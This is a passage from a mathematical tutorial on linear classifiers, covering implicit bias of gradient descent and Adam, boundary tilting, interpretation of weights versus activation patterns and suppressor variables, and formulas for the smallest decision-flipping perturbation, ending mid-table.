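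On separable data, this process ends after a finite number of mistakes. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, the weights start at zero, no input is longer than R, and some unit vector u defines a boundary that separates the classes with every input at least γ away from it. Each mistake raises w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u is at least kγ. Each mistake also raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because the cross term 2y(w·x) is zero or negative whenever the classifier is wrong. So kγ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√k, which means k is at most (R/γ)².

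The proof guarantees a separating normal but not a particular one, and the normal that the rule finds can depend on the order of the examples. Suppose there is one positive example, (4, 1), and one negative example, (−1, −4), the classifier has no bias, and a score of zero counts as a mistake. If the positive example comes first, the rule sets w = (4, 1), which also classifies the negative example correctly, so training stops. If the negative example comes first, training stops at w = (1, 4). In both cases the first example lies 4.12 from the boundary and the other 1.94.

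### The maximum-margin rule

The maximum-margin rule chooses the boundary whose distance to the closest training example is as large as possible. In the two-point example, this boundary's normal has direction (1, 1), and both points are 3.54 from the boundary.

To turn this into a calculation, scale w and b so that the closest example has a score of 1 or −1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so maximising the distance means making w as short as possible:

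minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

The solution depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, which are called support vectors. Its normal is a weighted sum of the vectors yx for these examples, with no negative weights. Moving any other example has no effect as long as it stays beyond the margin. Fisher's rule, by contrast, uses every example to compute the averages and covariances.

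If the classes overlap, no w satisfies all the constraints. Support vector machines then allow violations and add a penalty, called the hinge loss, for each one. The penalty is 1 − m when m = y(w·x + b) is below 1, and zero otherwise.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the penalty ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as m rises but never reaches zero. Gradient descent lowers the total penalty in small steps. Each step adds to the weights, for every training example, the vector

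η yx / (1 + e^m)

where η is the step size. An example on the boundary has m = 0 and contributes half of ηyx. One that is right with m = 5 contributes less than 1% of ηyx, and one that is wrong with m = −5 contributes over 99%.

When the weights start at zero, every example has m = 0 and contributes equally to the first step. If the classes are the same size, that step moves the weights along the difference between the class means, which is the normal of the nearest-centroid classifier. How the normal changes after that depends on whether the classes overlap.

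With plenty of overlapping data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, logistic regression arrives at Fisher's normal. Each class's log density is quadratic in x, but the quadratic terms are identical and cancel in the difference. The true log-odds of the positive class are therefore a linear function of x with weights Σ⁻¹δ, and logistic regression estimates those log-odds. Under this assumption about the classes, the logistic value can also be read as a probability.

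On separable data, the penalty has no minimum, because once w separates the classes, doubling w and b always lowers it further. The weights therefore grow forever during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin normal. The penalty has no margin term, so this preference comes from the training algorithm instead of the stated objective. Such a preference is called an implicit bias.

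This happens because e^(−m) shrinks at different rates for different examples. For almost every separable dataset, the weights after t steps are ŵ ln t plus a vector of bounded length, where ŵ solves the maximum-margin problem. A support vector has ŵ·yx = 1, so its contribution shrinks like 1/t. The contribution of an example twice as far from the boundary shrinks like 1/t². After 1,000 steps, the two contributions are a thousandth and a millionth, up to constant factors. Eventually only support vectors move the weights, so the weights become a sum of support vectors, as in the maximum-margin solution.

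The normal converges extremely slowly. After t steps, the total penalty falls like 1/t, but the gap between the normal and its limit shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving the gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps. If training stops after a reasonable time, the normal may still be some way from the maximum-margin one, even with no training errors and a tiny penalty.

Soudry and colleagues argue that a rising average penalty on held-out examples isn't enough reason to stop training, because the number of errors may still be falling. As the weights grow, so does the penalty on each held-out example that the classifier gets wrong. They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, which the theorem doesn't cover. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, its error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the average penalty on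 them rose from 0.77 to 1.18.

The result has several conditions:

- **The bias.** The theorem covers boundaries through the origin. Appending a 1 to every input extends it to classifiers with a bias, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b² and may differ from the usual maximum-margin solution.
- **The penalty.** Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the limit is the same for many penalties that fall faster than any power of m, but not for those with heavier tails.
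- **The step size.** The steps must be small enough for the proof to work. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, analyse larger steps on symmetric data. The direction still tends to the maximum-margin one, but large steps can leave or even amplify components at right angles to it, which persist for any finite training time.

Training data are usually linearly separable when features far outnumber examples. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this separability to apply its results on maximum-margin classifiers to logistic regression trained by gradient descent.

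### What gradient descent never corrects

Every gradient step for a linear classifier adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. This holds for any penalty that depends on the input only through the score, because the score's gradient with respect to w is x. After any number of steps,

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n

where w₀ holds the starting weights and the c's are numbers. If v is perpendicular to every training input, then w·v = w₀·v, whatever the labels are and however long training lasts. The part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs stays exactly as it was. The perceptron rule has the same property, and so does gradient descent on a few examples at a time.

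With 500 training images of 784 pixels each, at least 284 independent directions are perpendicular to every image. The classifier's response to changes in those directions comes entirely from its starting weights.

Suppose the two-point example has a third feature that is zero in both training inputs, which become (4, 1, 0) and (−1, −4, 0). Logistic regression without a bias, started at w₀ = (0, 0, 0.5) with a step size of 0.04, reaches weights of about (2.76, 2.76, 0.5) after a million steps. The third weight stays at its initial value because the third feature is zero in both examples. The classifier separates the examples, with scores of 13.8 and −13.8. The new input (4, 1, −40) matches the positive example except in the third feature, which adds −20 to the score. The total is −6.2, so the classifier puts the input in the negative class.

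The leftover part keeps its length while the rest of w grows, so its share of the direction shrinks toward zero. This is consistent with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, which holds for any starting weights. But w grows only logarithmically, so the leftover part still turns the normal 7.3 degrees away from its limit after a million steps, and 3.7 degrees after a trillion. In regression with squared error, the leftover part matters even more, because the other weights converge to finite values instead of growing.

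The same thing happens in the first layer of a neural network. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace. Training leaves the first-layer weights at their random starting values in every direction perpendicular to the subspace. If the subspace has half as many dimensions as the input space and half of the network's units are active for an input, then with high probability the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length of at least 0.35. Small changes to the input in these directions can then flip the output, even though the training data never vary in them.

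Real data fit this description only approximately. Melamed and colleagues find that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance of the MNIST handwritten digits, a standard set of 784-pixel images. The data still vary slightly in many of the other directions, so gradient descent corrects the weights there too, but slowly. The description is exact for pixels that are black in every training image, because their weights never change.

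### Zero starts, weight decay and Adam

If a linear classifier's weights start at zero, their component perpendicular to all the training inputs stays zero, so the trained classifier ignores every direction perpendicular to those inputs. This is a sensible default, although a feature that never varied in training can vary later.

Weight decay gradually removes the leftover part by shrinking every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. This is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the squared length of w to the objective, which is called l2 regularisation. The gradient of the original objective has no component perpendicular to the data, so after t steps the leftover part is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. If ηλ is 0.0004, the weight of 0.5 in the example falls to about 0.009 after 10,000 steps. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025)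 derives a formula of the same form for networks with several linear layers.

Weight decay also stops the other weights from growing forever, so the direction no longer tends exactly to the maximum-margin one. Soudry and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that it approaches the maximum-margin direction as the weight decay strength λ goes to zero.

Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If we ignore the averaging over time, the step for a weight with gradient g is proportional to −g/(|g| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When gradients are much larger than ε, every weight moves by about the same amount, and the sign of its gradient determines whether it increases or decreases.

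Adam's steps are therefore not sums of training inputs. With the single positive example (4, 1), gradient descent from zero always moves along (4, 1) and keeps w perpendicular to (1, −4). Adam's first step goes along (1, 1), which isn't perpendicular to (1, −4), so the classifier starts to respond to changes along (1, −4) even though the data contain no information about that direction. But if a feature is zero in every training example, the gradient for its weight is zero and Adam leaves the weight unchanged, as gradient descent does, so switching to Adam would not correct the weight of 0.5 in the example above.

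Adam also has a different implicit bias from gradient descent. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), Adam tends towards a direction that maximises the smallest score, counted as positive for correct decisions, divided by the largest absolute weight. Gradient descent maximises the smallest score divided by the length of w. For the single example (4, 1), the best direction is (1, 1) under Adam's criterion and (4, 1) under gradient descent's.

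That result leaves out ε. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyzes Adam with a small positive ε when each step uses the whole training set. Adam first comes close to its own preferred direction. As training succeeds, the gradients shrink below ε, the steps become proportional to ordinary gradient steps, and the direction slowly turns toward the maximum-margin normal. The speed of this turn depends on how the step size shrinks. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the steps become proportional to gradient steps after a time of order (ln 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, up to an unknown constant factor. Reaching a given ordinary margin above that of Adam's first direction takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size falls like 1/t, that number grows exponentially. In practice, training can easily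 end before the direction turns toward the maximum-margin normal.

The normal also depends on how Adam batches the examples. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which the normal converges to the ordinary maximum-margin direction when Adam uses one example per step. So knowing that a linear classifier was trained with Adam isn't enough to predict its normal.

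### Regularisation and the tilting angle

L2 regularisation removes leftover weights and also controls how far the normal tilts away from the class-mean difference. Tanay and Griffin explain the second effect through the length of w, which sets how quickly the loss changes with distance from the boundary.

If strong regularisation keeps w short and the bias is small, every training example has a score near zero, and its hinge loss is 1 − m. The average loss is 1 − (‖w‖ × mean distance). Without lengthening w, training can lower this loss only by raising the mean distance, which means reducing the tilting angle to zero. If weak regularisation lets w grow long, correctly classified examples contribute almost nothing to the loss unless they are very close to the boundary. Most of the loss then comes from misclassified examples, and the normal tilts to fit them.

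Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they trained 81 support vector machines on 3,000 images per class, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 10 million. At the highest values of λ, the normals were parallel to the class-mean difference. As λ fell, the normals tilted toward directions in which the images vary little, the training error fell, and the mean distance shrank. The tilt was stronger for pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7 and 9, than for easy pairs, such as 0 and 1. The error on new images was lowest at an intermediate λ.

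The bias cancels out of the formula for the mean distance, so a boundary can have the best possible mean distance and still lie in the wrong place. For this reason, some classifiers, such as the one for 1 and 8, had very high error rates at the highest λ, where regularisation was strongest.

A similar adjustment to Fisher's rule adds a constant λ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. This limits the weight on low-variance features and makes the matrix invertible if it wasn't already. The table applies this to the example with class-mean difference (2, 0.2).

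| Constant added to the variances | Normal proportional to | Tilting angle | Accuracy | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher's rule) | (2, 20) | 78.6° | 92% | 0.199 |
| 0.01 | (1.98, 10) | 73.1° | 91% | 0.292 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | 39.3° | 86% | 0.778 |
| Very large (centroid rule) | (2, 0.2) | 0° | 84% | 1.005 |

The accuracy lost per unit of added distance varies from step to step. The first step raises the mean distance by almost half and lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers accuracy by nearly five more points.

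Tilting can also bring the boundary closer to the examples without improving accuracy. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin show that tilting can make a classifier arbitrarily sensitive without changing its classification performance. In the example with the unused third feature, raising the third weight from 0.5 to 50 tilts the normal to almost 90 degrees from the class-mean difference. The training scores stay at 13.8 and −13.8, but w becomes so much longer that each example's distance from the boundary falls from 3.5 to 0.28.

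Tanay and Griffin's working hypothesis is that boundaries tilt because training overfits noisy examples. Their MNIST results support this for small λ, where reducing λ further lowers the training error but raises the error on new images. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though, because Fisher's rule in the worked example uses the exact averages and covariances, so it has no noisy sample to overfit. It still tilts by 78.6 degrees because the second feature helps. The tilting angle alone therefore can't show whether a classifier uses a useful steady feature or a memorised accident. One way to find out is to test whether the tilted classifier makes fewer errors on new data than one trained with stronger regularisation.

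## Deciding which input features matter

Asking which features matter to a linear classifier can mean three different things:

- Sensitivity: which changes to an input change its score?
- Score variance: which features make the score differ between real inputs?
- Class information: which features are related to the class?

A feature can matter in one sense and not in another. In the earlier example, one feature was zero in every training input, and its weight was still 0.5 after training. The score is sensitive to that feature, but the feature adds nothing to the variance of the training scores, and we can't tell from the training data whether it is related to the class.

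### Sensitivity depends on the units

Raising feature j by one unit while holding the others fixed changes the score by exactly w_j, whatever the input. The weight w_j is therefore the score's sensitivity to feature j.

However, comparing two weights means comparing the effect of one unit of one feature with the effect of one unit of another, and changing the units changes the weights without changing any decision.

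The most sensitive direction depends on the units too. Among all changes of the same l2 length, the one along w changes the score most. With w = (1, 2), this change moves the second feature twice as far as the first. Recording the second feature in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and reduces its weight to 0.2. The most sensitive direction becomes (1, 0.2), which is (1, 0.02) in the original units. The classifier still makes the same decisions, but its most sensitive direction is now almost entirely along the first feature.

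The right units depend on the purpose. If the features are sensor readings and each sensor can drift by a known amount, it makes sense to measure each feature in units of its sensor's drift. Without such knowledge, the usual choice is to divide each feature by its standard deviation σ_j, which changes its weight from w_j to w_jσ_j.

### Which features make the score vary

w_jσ_j is also the standard deviation of w_jx_j, the part of the score that comes from feature j. It doesn't depend on the feature's units, because changing them multiplies σ_j and divides w_j by the same number. In the earlier example where Fisher's rule raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, the weights were 2 and 20, and the standard deviations within each class were 1 and 0.1. The two features therefore contributed equally to the score variance within a class, even though one weight was ten times the other.

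The score variance is the sum of the squares (w_jσ_j)² if the features are uncorrelated. Correlation adds a covariance term 2w_iw_j Cov(x_i, x_j) for each pair of correlated features, which can't be attributed to either feature alone. One convention splits each term equally between the two features.

Principal components avoid this problem. They are perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … along which the data are uncorrelated, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. If the data have variance λ_k along the unit vector e_k, then

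variance of the score = λ₁(w·e₁)² + λ₂(w·e₂)² + …

Each term is one component's contribution, and there are no cross terms. The drawbacks are that a component usually mixes many features and that the components depend on the features' units.

### A large weight on an uninformative feature

A feature can have the largest weight in the best possible classifier and still carry no information about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels, x₁ and x₂, and two Gaussian classes. I​n the calculation below, the classes are equally common. Their means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and both have the covariance matrix

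Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it can't help to tell them apart. Fisher's rule, which is optimal here, sets w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ, where δ = (3, 0) is the class-mean difference. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

Σ⁻¹δ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3)/0.063 = (7.14, 14.29)

which is proportional to (1, 2). The uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one.

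This is because x₂ measures some of the noise in x₁. Within a class, when x₂ is one unit above its average, x₁ is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units below its average. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels this predictable part of the noise. The class means of the score stay at 1.5 and −1.5, but the variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42.

The total variance also includes the spread between the class means, which is 1.5² = 2.25 for both x₁ and the combined score. With labels of 1 and −1, each one's correlation with the class is 1.5 divided by the square root of its total variance.

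| Quantity | Variance within a class | Total variance | Correlation with the class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1.02 | 3.27 | 0.83 | 93% |
| x₂ alone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.42 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 99% |

Haufe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.04 for x₂, which comes from a finite sample.

A feature like x₂, which has no statistical relation to the class but gets weight because it cancels noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a more familiar example, in which a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The best linear score is proportional to glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate, which subtracts the effect of breakfast. Someone who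 took the negative weight on carbohydrate as evidence about health would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe note that some older definitions of suppression contradict each other. Their own definition is causal and also covers features that carry some class information.

The score variance in the two-channel example gives yet another ranking. The values of w_jσ_j are 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂, so x₂ contributes less despite its larger weight. The covariance between the two features reduces the score variance by 1.20, so the score varies less with both features than with x₁ alone.

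The second principal component lies close to the x₂ axis and accounts for under 4% of the variance in the data. As a result, it contributes only 20% of the score variance, even though it contains 87% of the squared length of w.

### From filters to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector a filter because it extracts a signal from the data while blocking noise. To find where the signal appears in the data, they use the activation pattern, which describes how the features change with the score.

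Subtract the averages from the inputs and the score s, and write each input as

x = as + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(x, s) = a Var(s). Since s = w·x, the covariance of x with s is Cov(x)w, where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The pattern is therefore

a = Cov(x)w / Var(s)

Dividing by the variance of the score affects only the length of a, so people often leave this step out. Fitting a separate regression that predicts each feature from the score gives the same vector. With several correlated scores, the formula multiplies by the inverse of their covariance matrix instead of dividing by one variance.

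In the two-channel example, the total covariance matrix is [[3.27, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0), and dividing by the score variance of 2.67 gives (1, 0). When the score rises by one, on average x₁ rises by one and x₂ doesn't change.

For Fisher's rule, the pattern is always parallel to the class-mean difference. With the covariance within each class, this takes one line, because Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. The total covariance adds the spread between the class means. If a fraction p of the inputs are positive, multiplying the total covariance by w gives

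Σw + p(1 − p)(δ·w)δ = [1 + p(1 − p)(δ·w)]δ

The expression in square brackets is a number, so the direction is still that of δ.

One can therefore get this pattern by subtracting one class average from the other, without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that, for interpretation, Fisher's rule offers nothing beyond analyzing one feature at a time. The pattern in this case describes the data and contains no information about how the classifier cancels noise.

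The pattern also solves the problem with units. We can measure the size of a change v by its Mahalanobis distance, √(v·Σ⁻¹v), instead of its l2 length. This counts a change as smaller in directions where the data vary more. Substituting v = Σ^(1/2)u turns the distance into the ordinary length of u and the score change into (Σ^(1/2)w)·u, which is largest for a given length when u is parallel to Σ^(1/2)w. The most sensitive direction is then v ∝ Σw, the activation pattern computed with Σ. Changing a feature's units rescales its entry in the pattern just as it rescales the feature, so the pattern describes the same physical change in any units. But this change resembles ordinary variation in the data, so the pattern doesn't help someone worried about unusual inputs.

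### How well patterns recover a signal

Haufe and colleagues tested filters and patterns on simulated data, where they knew the correct answer. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements from 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The class signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so the upper-right corner contained the distractor but no class signal.

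All the trained classifiers put large weights on the upper-right corner, and these weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The weights of an unregularised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. An l1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, raised the correlation to 0.65, and an l2 penalty raised it to 0.76. The activation patterns of the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. A sparsity penalty therefore doesn't make the weights a reliable map of the signal.

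The covariance of each channel with the class label did as well as the patterns, but correlation with the label reached only 0.87. The correlation was low in the upper-left corner because the distractor raised the total variance there, although the signal was as strong as in the lower left. Covariance, by contrast, can be higher for a channel with a very large artefact slightly related to the class than for a channel with a weak but clean signal. Covariance also depends on the units, so correlation is better for comparing features such as income and age.

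### When the pattern is misleading

An activation pattern shows how features vary with the classifier's score, which may contain noise. In the two-channel example, the centroid rule uses w = (1, 0), and its pattern is proportional to (3.27, −0.30). Although x₂ has no weight and no relation to the class, its entry is non-zero because the score still contains the noise that x₂ measures. Fisher's rule removes that noise by giving x₂ a large weight, and the entry becomes zero.

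Regularisation has a similar effect. Adding 0.1 to both variances before inverting Σ changes the weights to (1, 1.2) and the pattern to (2.91, −0.12). Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. If the labels are available, a more direct remedy is to compute each feature's covariance with the label instead of the score.

Zero covariance with the label means only that a feature has the same average in both classes. The feature could still be informative if its spread differs between the classes, or it could be informative only in combination with another feature, as in exclusive-or.

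Whitening removes the correlations between features before training. If the features also have the same variance, the weights and the pattern are parallel, but this may not make patterns unnecessary. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) investigates whether whitening removes the influence of suppressors. In the two-channel example, the answer depends on the type of whitening. One version keeps x₂, replaces x₁ with x₁ + 2x₂ and rescales both. The new classifier then gives x₂ a weight of zero, but only because the other feature now contains it. Another common version, which keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones, leaves the second feature with 0.38 times the weight of the first.

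### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor

Many explanation methods assign an importance to each feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how much importance a range of these methods assign to a suppressor. They used a general version of the two-channel example, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights are proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂), so the suppressor has a non-zero weight whenever c isn't zero.

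| Method | What it computes | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the score, which here is the weight | Non-zero |
| LIME | The weights of a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs near one input | Non-zero |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient added up along a path from a reference input | Non-zero |
| Pixel flipping | The rise in error after removing a feature | Non-zero |
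| Permutation importance | The rise in error after shuffling a feature's values | Non-zero |
| Partial dependence plot | The average score after setting a feature to a given value | Non-zero |
| SHAP | A feature's average effect on the prediction as features are revealed in different orders | Non-zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | The nearest input on the decision boundary | Non-zero |
| Marginal plot | The average score of the inputs that have a given feature value | Zero |
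| FIRM | The standard deviation of the marginal plot's curve | Zero |
| Activation pattern | The covariance of a feature with the score | Zero |
| Shapley values of R² | Each feature's share of the explained variance | Zero without retraining |

Wilming and colleagues give a formula for integrated gradients that contains squared feature values. A linear score has a constant gradient, so a feature's importance should be its weight w_j times the difference between its value and its value in the reference input. Their conclusion is the same with either formula.

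The difference between the two kinds of plot explains most of the table. A partial dependence plot changes x₂ and holds x₁ fixed, so in Haufe's example the score rises by 2 for each unit increase in x₂. A marginal plot compares real inputs with different values of x₂. Among these, x₁ falls by an average of 2 for each unit increase in x₂, so the average score stays the same. The methods that give zero all use the correlations in the data.

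Permutation importance can be especially misleading here. Shuffling x₂ in Haufe's example reduces accuracy from 99% to 88%, below the 93% that x₁ achieves alone, because the shuffled x₂ adds noise of its own instead of cancelling the noise in x₁.

The last row of the table depends on whether one retrains the regression for each set of features. In Haufe's example, R², the fraction of the label's variance that a regression explains, is 0.69 for x₁ alone, zero for x₂ alone and 0.84 for both. With retraining, x₂ gets half of the increase from 0.69 to 0.84, or about 0.08. If one keeps the weights of the full model throughout, x₂ gets zero.

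Wilming and colleagues count any non-zero importance for a suppressor as an error because they define importance to require a statistical association with the class. This requirement is reasonable for someone looking for disease markers, but it assumes the user wants to know which features carry information about the class. They also note that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the class, and that it is unclear how much importance a slightly informative one should get.

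### Extending patterns to non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single weight vector, but a linear model can approximate it near any one input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this approximation to define a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does. It then computes that linear model's activation pattern from the training data, giving more weight to examples near the input.

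One example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The score (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes the distractor and equals s₁s₂.

When s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.5 and d = 2, the input is x = (3, −1.5, 2). The gradient of the score there is (0.5, 1, 0.5), which gives x₃ as much importance as x₁. The local linear score, 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, equals 0.5s₁ + s₂ because the distractor cancels. If both signals have variance 1, the covariances of the features with this score are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the pattern gives x₃ no importance. The zero is exact only if weighting nearby examples more heavily leaves the covariances unchanged, which requires a wide neighbourhood.

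Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images of simple shapes hidden in noise, where the correct pixels are known. It clearly outperformed the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks. The exception was a task with rotated and shifted shapes in correlated noise, where edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors don't use the classifier, so their success there comes from the sharp outlines of the shapes. They failed in the examples shown of brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

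For their comparison, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against known correct answers, which aren't available in real tasks. PatternLocal needs enough training data near the input, and it works best when images are aligned so that the same pixel shows the same body part in each scan. *Feature salience* (2026) raises the concern that explanation methods may assign importance to watermarks and sharp edges whether or not these features are informative.

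### Why the weights still matter

None of these results shows that the weights are an incorrect measure of the classifier's sensitivity to each feature. In Haufe's example, the input (−0.4, 0) has a score of −0.4. Raising x₂ to 0.3 raises the score to 0.2 and changes the decision. An explanation that gives x₂ zero importance would leave out this effect.

Faults in the second sensor also reduce accuracy, even though its reading, x₂, carries no class information. If the sensor fails and always reads zero, accuracy falls from 99% to 93%. If it produces random values with the usual variance, accuracy falls to 88%. An engineer deciding which sensors need a backup should therefore consider both the weights and the size of the likely faults.

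Haufe and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of brain recordings. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a filter that extracts the signal accurately, whatever its weights look like. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from, and the filter's weights could point to the wrong tissue.

Gjølbye and colleagues also want to explain the model and not just the task, so they compute the pattern from the local model's output instead of the true label. But the pattern still combines the model's weights with the correlations in the data. Two classifiers with very different weights can have the same pattern if they are used on different data, so we can't predict from the pattern alone how a classifier will respond when those correlations change.

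### Causal limits of weights and patterns

A weight gives the effect on the score of changing one number in the input while the others stay fixed. Changing the quantity that number measures may change other features too. In the diabetes example, editing the record to add 10 units of carbohydrate lowers the score by 4. Feeding the patient 10 more units also raises the measured glucose by 4, so the score doesn't change on average.

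Patterns also support only limited causal conclusions. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) compare two kinds of feature relevance in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. A feature is relevant for encoding if it is associated with the experimental condition on its own, and relevant for decoding if it adds information about the condition once all the other features are known. A pattern mainly reflects relevance for encoding, while the weights of an optimal linear classifier for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance reflect relevance for decoding.

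We can infer little about causes from which features help with decoding. Suppose a stimulus affects x₁, and x₂ also affects x₁. Then x₂ is again a suppressor, and it helps decode the stimulus even though the stimulus has no effect on it. Now suppose the stimulus affects x₁, which affects x₂. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds no information about the stimulus, so the best weight on x₂ is zero even though the stimulus affects it.

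Relevance for encoding supports a causal conclusion when the experimenter assigns the stimulus at random before measuring the features. Any feature associated with the stimulus must then be an effect of it, whether direct or indirect. If the class is instead defined by a response that follows the brain activity, the association could mean that the activity causes the response or that both have a common cause.

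Weichwald and colleagues show that using both kinds of relevance can help. If a feature is associated with the stimulus but adds nothing once the other features are known, it can only be an indirect effect of the stimulus, assuming that the measured independences reflect the causal structure. In brain recordings of people told to rest or to plan a reaching movement, they found evidence that rhythms in sensorimotor or visual areas responded directly to the instruction, while activity in some higher areas responded only through other processes. "Direct" is relative to the features measured, since an unmeasured process could always lie in between.

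Martin and Haufe instead build causal knowledge into the importance measure. Their method calculates how informative a feature would be if an experimenter set the other features by intervention rather than observing them. In the diabetes example, this gives carbohydrate no importance. The method requires the user to know which variables affect which, and this generally can't be worked out from observational data alone.

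### Which quantity to use

For a two-class linear classifier, the table below matches each question with a quantity. With several classes, the difference between two classes' weight vectors replaces w.

| Question | Quantity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond if one feature changes and the rest stay fixed? | w_j | Depends on the feature's units |
| How much does a feature's own term vary across real inputs? | w_jσ_j | Leaves out correlations with other features |
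| Which directions in the data produce the score variance? | λ_k(w·e_k)² for each principal component | Components mix features and depend on units |
| Which features move with the score? | Cov(x)w | Includes any noise left in the score |
| Which features have different averages in the two classes? | The class-mean difference | Misses differences in spread and combinations of features |
| How much accuracy does a feature add to the others? | The drop in accuracy after retraining without it | Can be zero for an informative feature that duplicates another |
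| What would happen if someone changed the feature in the world? | An experiment or a causal model | Needs more than the classifier and its training data |

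## Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to flip the decision. Finding the smallest one takes a search for most models, but for a linear classifier, a short formula gives both the perturbation and its size, given a norm to measure it.

### The formula

Adding a change η to an input changes the score by w·η, whatever the input is. If the score is s, the input reaches the boundary when w·η = −s, and a slightly longer step in the same direction flips the decision. Finding the smallest such change therefore means finding the direction that changes the score most for a given step size.

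The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·η among all changes of size one. Doubling a change doubles its effect, so a change of size ‖η‖ can move the score by at most ‖η‖ ‖w‖*. Moving it by |s| therefore takes a change of size at least

smallest flipping change = |s| / ‖w‖*

The bound is exact. If v is a change of size one that reaches the largest value, then −(s/‖w‖*)v brings the score to zero.

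Under the l2 norm, the change with the largest effect points along w, so the dual norm is the ordinary length of w and the formula gives the same distance from the boundary as before. The smallest change is −(s/‖w‖²)w. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, add a small constant to |s| in this formula so that the input lands just past the boundary rather than on it.

Under the l-infinity norm, a change of size one can move each coordinate by up to 1. Coordinate j contributes at most |w_j| to the score, which it does when it moves by 1 in the direction of the sign of w_j. The dual norm is therefore the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, and the flipping change is −(s/‖w‖₁) sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with 1, −1 or 0 according to its sign.

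Under the l1 norm, the absolute values of a unit change's coordinates sum to 1. Such a change moves the classifier's score the most when it alters only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the absolute value of that weight.

The first worked example had w = (3, 4, 0), b = −10 and the input (2, 3, 7), with a score of 8.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Smallest size | Change | Point on the boundary |
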